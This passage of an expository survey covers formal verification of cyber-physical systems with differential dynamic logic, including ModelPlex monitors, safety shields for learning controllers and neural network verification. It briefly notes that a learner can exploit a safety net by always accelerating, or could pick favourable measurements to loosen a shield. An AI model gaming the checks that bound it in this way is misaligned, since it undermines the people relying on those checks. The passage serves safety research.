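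The surgical robot is a better example of a fault in someone else's design. A group at Johns Hopkins University had built an experimental robot for operations at the base of the skull, close to major nerves and arteries. Its software was meant to push back when the surgeon moved a tool towards a forbidden area. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues proved that the algorithm was unsafe in general and described exactly what could go wrong. They then used an extension of dL to develop a new algorithm and proved it safe. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013), a tutorial version of the case, simplifies the algorithm and proves that it keeps the tool behind a single boundary.

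The robot and ACAS X studies show that attempting a proof can uncover a design flaw, and the train study shows that it can yield the exact conditions for safety. None of these studies measures how many accidents the method prevents, which would require records of comparable systems in use, with and without verification. They also do not show how often the method would succeed on a randomly chosen design, because researchers choose cases that look manageable and rarely publish failed attempts.

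Platzer is also a co-author of all of these studies, though outsiders took part. The FAA sponsored the ACAS X work, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory contributed to it, and the train *Case Study* on Symbolaris lists a 2017 paper on air pressure brakes that Platzer's group wrote with three outside authors. The closest to independent use is work by Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), who included Jeannin but not Platzer. They worked out regions in which each advisory is safe and used them to check a neural network that compresses a collision avoidance table, using a different verification tool, Reluplex. This suggests that the safe-region approach has spread further than dL.

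Access to real designs is part of the difficulty. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), by researchers outside Platzer's group, reports that realistic studies that are not proprietary are hard to find. They deliberately chose a system that another group had developed and that other researchers could obtain. More cases of that kind, with dL used by people who did not help to create it, would reveal more about the method than another success by its inventors.

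### Checking the model while the machine runs

Every proof so far concerns a model, and the machine may behave differently. Platzer's Marktoberdorf overview illustrates the problem with a verified model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it again would not make any car safer. A better model of the car would help, but someone would still have to show that it is accurate, and another model cannot show that.

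Platzer's answer is ModelPlex, which compares the model with measurements from the running machine. For the car before the stop line, ModelPlex starts with a dL formula stating that one round of the verified loop can lead from the previous measurements to the new ones. The formula uses ⟨⟩ because a single matching run is enough. Before the car drives, the axioms of dL reduce the formula to an arithmetic check, called a monitor, and KeYmaera X produces a proof that the monitor is correct.

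The monitor has one part for the controller and one for the motion. Let a⁺ be the acceleration that the controller requests, and χ the earlier test of whether the car could accelerate for ε seconds and still stop in time. With ∨ for "or", the first part is

a⁺ = −b ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ χ).

With the earlier numbers, χ requires 54.35 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second. If the controller issues a command to accelerate with 50 metres left, the monitor rejects it and the car brakes instead, in time to stop. The second part checks afterwards that the new speed and position fit the model's equations and that no more than ε seconds have passed.

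If the car starts in a permitted state and passes both checks in every round, its recorded history is a run of the verified model. The safety formula covers all runs of that model, so the car has not crossed the line. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) writes that the implementation is safe as long as it satisfies the monitor. The controller itself needs no proof, so engineers can use complicated software, including software that learns, with a simple check.

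An older technique, Simplex, also switches to a safe fallback when a controller misbehaves. ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and it checks the system's physical behavior as well as the controller's decisions.

The meaning of a failed check depends on which part failed. If the controller made a bad request, the model is still accurate and the proof guarantees that braking is safe. If the car moved differently from the model, that guarantee is gone. Suppose the car starts braking 45 metres from the line, but worn brakes slow it by only 4 metres per second every second instead of 5. Half a second later, it is travelling at 18 metres per second instead of the predicted 17.5, and the monitor correctly raises an alarm. But the car now needs 40.5 metres to stop and has only 35.5 left.

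Engineers can reduce this risk by proving safety for the weakest brakes they expect, or for a range of disturbances, as Platzer and Quesel did for trains. The car then keeps a larger distance and reacts more cautiously. But engineers still have to decide how weak the brakes could be, and the monitor can only detect a mistake in that decision afterwards.

The monitor can also raise false alarms when a model is too exact, because it detects any departure from the model, whether or not the departure is dangerous. Platzer's ball model assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces. A real ball bounces lower each time, so it fails the check even though it stays between the ground and its starting height, which is all the safety property requires. This is another reason to build models that allow a range of behaviour.

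Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar check for ACAS X in 2015. Before an advisory reached the pilot, the system would test it against the safe regions and replace it if necessary. They were also discussing with the developers two ways to build the safe regions into the scores instead. A check on the final advisory gives the strongest guarantee but adds a component to the aircraft's decision system.

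### From monitor to machine code

A ModelPlex monitor still uses exact real numbers, which an ordinary processor cannot handle. Rounding could turn a distance just below the limit into one just above it, and the monitor would then approve an unsafe request. A programmer could also make a mistake when translating the formula into code.

VeriPhy, a set of tools by Bohrer, Platzer and others, closes this gap. It starts with the monitors that ModelPlex derives from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. It replaces exact numbers with intervals guaranteed to contain them, so rounding can cause an unnecessary rejection but not a wrong approval. The verified compiler CakeML then translates the result into machine code for common processors. A chain of proofs in several theorem provers connects the first step to the last. The finished program takes requests from any controller, passes on those that satisfy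 the monitor and replaces the others with a safe action. It also reports when the physical motion departs from the model.

This removes programming and rounding errors as reasons to doubt the proof, but the guarantee still depends on the sensors, because the monitor's only information comes from them. Platzer acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if sensor errors stay within known bounds, and that if every sensor and actuator could be arbitrarily wrong, no proof could connect the computer's picture of the world with reality.

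As practical evidence, he cites a 2019 study by Bohrer and colleagues in which ground robots drove between waypoints under such a safety monitor, which he describes as a small-scale demonstration. A ground robot can usually stop when its monitor raises an alarm, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers would have to prove that some other fallback is safe.

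## Extending the case to systems that learn

Because a ModelPlex monitor can check any controller's requests, Platzer could extend his argument to machine learning, first with Nathan Fulton in 2018 and then in the 2019 survey. In the survey, he starts from what he takes to be a consensus that self-driving cars and drones need machine learning because nobody can program a response to every situation in advance. But a controller that responds flexibly is harder to predict, and an autonomous machine has no human nearby to step in when it makes a mistake.

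In reinforcement learning, a controller tries an action, observes the outcome and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the outcome was good. For systems with finitely many states, there are theorems about when this works. A car has infinitely many states, so no amount of practice can cover every action in every state. This repeats the 2012 argument against testing, including its exception for systems with known bounds.

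### Choosing among safe actions

The safety proof for the car before the stop line covers every sequence of permitted choices between accelerating and braking, so it still holds when a learner makes those choices. Learning can then be used to improve performance, such as the speed or comfort of the ride, while logic is used to ensure safety. The monitor can also speed up training because it rejects an unsafe action at once. Without it, a learner that crashes has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the crash.

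Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method, Justified Speculative Control, restricts the learner to permitted actions as long as its surroundings behave as the model predicts. When they don't, the proof no longer applies, but the learner can use a score for how far reality has departed from the model to return to conditions that fit it. The learner recovered this way in experiments, but Platzer points out that observing a recovery does not prove safety.

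Their 2019 method starts with several candidate models. In one, a car's brakes might slow it by 4 metres per second every second, and in another by 5. The learner takes only actions that are safe under both models, and looks for an experiment that tells them apart. Half a second of braking is enough, as in the earlier example of worn brakes. The learner is guaranteed to stay safe if one of the candidates is right, but not if the real figure is 3.

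A safety net can also lead a system to learn bad habits. In *Intersymbolic AI*, Platzer (2024) warns that a car might learn to accelerate at full speed all the time because the safety net will brake before impact. Such a car would satisfy its safety formula but be unpleasant to ride in. It would also keep returning to the edge of the safe region, where worn brakes or a wrong measurement matter most. Platzer therefore wants the net to interfere with learning as little as possible. In 2019, he advised keeping the monitor on after training.

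### Shields that learn about their surroundings

A shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces a machine's unsafe actions. A shield designed for the worst case can make the machine too cautious to be useful. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed shields that become less restrictive as the machine learns about its surroundings. One of their examples is a train on a track of unknown slope. Suppose its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, but a descent could cancel up to half of that. A train travelling at 20 metres per second would then need up to 400 metres to stop. If measurements show that the slope ahead can cancel at most a tenth, 222 metres is enough.

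The measurements are noisy, so the shield must average them and accept a small probability of error. The designer sets a limit on the total probability of error, which Feng and colleagues call the safety budget. The learner decides when to use the budget and how many measurements to combine. It must decide before it sees the measured values, because otherwise it could pick the ones that let it go faster. Feng and colleagues proved that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the budget, provided the environment fits the shield's assumptions.

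They tested the shields in simulation. The table gives averages over repeated training runs, and a higher reward means better performance.

| Task | Training crashes without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with adaptive shield | Reward with fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
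| Train on smoother tracks, noisier sensors | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

No shielded learner crashed during or after training. Without a shield, the aircraft still crashed an average of 25 times in tests after training. Shielding reduced reward in four of the five settings, but the adaptive shield reduced it far less than the fixed one did. The robot needed the adaptive shield to learn anything useful. It had to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge, and a fixed shield cannot use what the lamp reveals.

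The guarantee is weaker than the record of no crashes suggests. It allowed the aircraft a one in ten million chance of failure per practice flight. The aircraft trained for 400,000 steps in flights of at most 40 steps, which makes at least 10,000 flights, so the bound on the chance of failure over the whole of training is no better than one in a thousand.

The shields also took expert work. Feng and colleagues had to prove 32 statements for the case studies. KeYmaera X could prove 27 with little or no help, and the researchers estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

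### Proving a neural network safe

A shield has to run as long as the machine does, and it needs a safe fallback. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to prove a neural network safe before it is used. For the car, their method would check that the network's output passes the monitor in every state that satisfies the loop invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x). This check concerns a single decision and involves no motion. The existing dL proof covers the motion and repeated decisions, so the car is safe however long it drives.

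Checking even one decision is hard. The networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. In any region of inputs where the same units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, so a program can check it region by region. But the number of regions can double with every unit, and conditions such as v² ≤ 2b(m − x) are not linear. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight lines, run existing network checkers on the result, and test each apparent counterexample against the exact condition.

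They applied this to networks that Julian and colleagues had trained to give collision warnings like those of ACAS X, using the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. Each previous advisory has its own network of 270 units. For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks they examined were safe, namely those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took around 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

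The two positive results are narrow. They leave out cases where the network gives no warning, and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The theorem also treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, so it doesn't account for rounding in the network's arithmetic. Still, a network of 270 units was large for a proof over all inputs and unlimited time, since comparable earlier work had not gone beyond 30 units.

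### A thousand safe runs and an unsafe network

The clearest comparison of testing with proof comes from a highway driving problem set by the ABZ conference, so Platzer's group supplied neither the task nor the simulator. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) first proved a general controller safe for a car in a single lane with one other car ahead or behind. They then trained a network to brake, coast or accelerate, and checked it against the proof.

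The verifier found that the network failed in 14,917 regions of counterexamples, and simulations starting from them produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. In a separate test, Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the car in front made an emergency stop. Every simulation started from a state in which a crash was avoidable, but the network crashed in 996 of them. Its training had included few emergency stops and had used stronger brakes than the test allowed.

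Prebet and colleagues tried two ways to protect the car. A monitor replaced unsafe actions with braking, while a shield let the network choose its preferred action among the safe ones. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs, and the average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. But the simulator differed so much from the model that the usual check of the surroundings would have switched the shield off in most states. They therefore checked only whether the car was in the safe region, and loosened the speed limits in that check. They also wrote the monitor in Python, without VeriPhy's guarantees about the code. So the absence of crashes is partly an experimental finding.

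Next they trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. By the statistics used earlier for the fuel system, this would give 99% confidence that the crash rate under the test conditions is below half a percent. The verifier nevertheless found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars.

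Both results can be correct. The test runs estimate how often the network crashes from typical starts, while the verifier searches for any start from which the network chooses wrongly. The crash counts don't measure how often a driver would encounter those starts, but an engineer with only the test results would have had no reason to look for those starts.

Of the simulated crashes, 221 happened even when the car braked as hard as it could, which the theorem rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, the crashes disappeared.

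### What the car can see

All of these controllers receive positions and speeds as numbers. A real car has to get them from cameras and other sensors, but a larger safety margin can allow for small errors. Suppose the measured distance to the stop line may be wrong by up to a metre, and the measured speed by up to half a metre per second. A car that reads 20 metres per second must then stop accelerating when the line appears to be about 57.7 metres away, instead of 54.35. A larger margin doesn't help if the camera misses the line.

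The guarantees depend on a bound on sensor error, and in the 2019 survey Platzer calls justifying such a bound "the true challenge". Justifying one is harder than the control problem because nobody has a formula for what a stop line or a pedestrian looks like in an image. In the 2024 paper, he gives the example of a network that learns to recognise rain from photographs. If all the rainy pictures were taken at night, the network may learn to recognise darkness instead. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would not expose the mistake.

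The same paper uses rain to show what logic can contribute. If rain always makes the road wet and the road is dry, then it isn't raining. Logic guarantees this inference, but judging from an image whether the road is dry is a task for a neural network. Platzer calls such combinations Intersymbolic AI. He compares them to the way people combine conscious and subconscious thought, and argues that symbolic and subsymbolic AI have complementary weaknesses. Logic is precise and its steps can be inspected, but people have to write down the facts it uses. Neural networks learn without such facts, but they need enormous amounts of data, and it is hard to tell whether a particular answer is right.

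This is a useful description of the shields and verified networks, but it defines a research field very loosely. Platzer's seven examples include a program that finds differential invariants with the help of linear programming, a standard numerical method that few people would call AI. He acknowledges that others had already proposed combining the two kinds of AI, for instance under the name neuro-symbolic AI, and that his examples lean towards his own work. The examples show that particular combinations succeed, but not that combining the two is generally better. A combination can also inherit weaknesses, as when a system misreads a photograph and then validly infers a wrong answer from it.

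### Language models that write proofs

Learning can also help with proof steps that have needed people, such as finding a loop invariant. A language model can generate a candidate, and if it is wrong, KeYmaera X rejects the proof.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X reports where the proof fails, and the model summarises what it has learned before trying again. They chose five difficult problems, none of which KeYmaera X could solve automatically. The system solved all five, within a limit of eight runs and $24 per problem. When the model received a full list of its past attempts instead of a summary, it solved only two.

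In one problem, a forest department must keep the numbers of predators and prey above fixed minimums. It can add animals but not remove them, and it doesn't know how long it will have to wait before it can add more. With x prey and y predators, the populations follow x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy. Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If a = 2, b = 0.1, d = 0.01 and g = 1, this balance point is 100 prey and 20 predators. If neither population starts above its balance point, the department can add enough animals to reach both, and the numbers then stay constant however long the wait is. The language model turned this idea into a 49-line proof, including the loop invariant.

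Another problem concerned the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. A human expert had needed three days to prove it, while the first successful batch of runs took 47 minutes and cost $6.90. The three-day figure is an anecdote about one person, and the researchers tested only five problems, which they chose themselves. Even so, the result weakens the long-standing objection that theorem proving takes too much expert time.

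*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the permitted actions in the first place. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, and works backwards from the goal. Suppose x must stay positive while it changes at rate v for as long as the environment chooses. Then v must not be negative when the motion starts. If the controller can first lower v by 1, it may do so only when v is at least 1. Loops require a guess, which the program then checks. The 2025 program solved none of the five new problems without special adjustments. The 2026 system, which uses a language model to make the guesses, solved four within a limit of $10 each and reached that limit on the fifth, the cooling system.

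### The right specification

A proof that a language model finds is as good as any other proof of the same formula, but the formula may not express what people want. For example, when Kabra and colleagues removed the planning step from their system, it produced verified solutions to three problems. One of these solutions satisfied the formal goal but did not match the user's description in ordinary language.

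The highway problem had a similar gap. According to the written specification, the "brake" action slows the car down. In the simulator's default settings, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 speeds up to 15 when told to "brake". Prebet and colleagues followed the document and changed the simulator's settings, but they acknowledge that they could have followed the simulator instead, and that other projects may have no such document. Their theorem also covers only one other car. Its fallback is to brake if that car is ahead and accelerate if it is behind, but a driver with cars both ahead and behind cannot do both.

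In an interview by Kamburjan (2023), *On The Relationship of AI And Programs*, Platzer said that programs need justification equally, "no matter what or who came up with them". He rejected the common view that verification matters more when a language model writes the program. The difference he sees is that human programmers have at least convinced themselves informally that their code does what they meant, whereas with a language model there is only the text it produces. He also expects AI to shift the need for human insight, not remove it. The later proof experiments fit this expectation so far, since the language model found the proofs but people still wrote the models of the forest and the power plant.

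### Agents without a physical model

Many AI systems don't control anything that moves. A language-model agent may write software, send messages or buy things, and none of the seven combinations in Platzer's 2024 paper puts safeguards around such an agent. Checking a language model directly, as Teuber and colleagues checked networks for collision warnings, is far from feasible. Their largest networks had 270 units, and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of units. Platzer says current language models have up to a trillion weights.

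A shield avoids this problem because it checks only the proposed action. It would work for a language model that sets a train's acceleration, since the train's equations are the same whatever controls it. The method also doesn't require differential equations, because a hybrid program can consist of discrete steps alone. A monitor could block an agent from deleting files outside one folder or spending more than a fixed sum. In these cases the state is easy to measure, the effect of each action is known, and refusing the action is usually a safe fallback.

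A rule against misleading the user meets none of these conditions. Whether a message misleads depends on what the reader believes and will do next, and no one has equations for that. Platzer describes writing down all the relevant facts about the world as nearly infeasible, and calls this a main weakness of symbolic AI. A shield could guarantee that the agent never exceeds its budget, but not that the agent's advice about how to spend the budget is honest.
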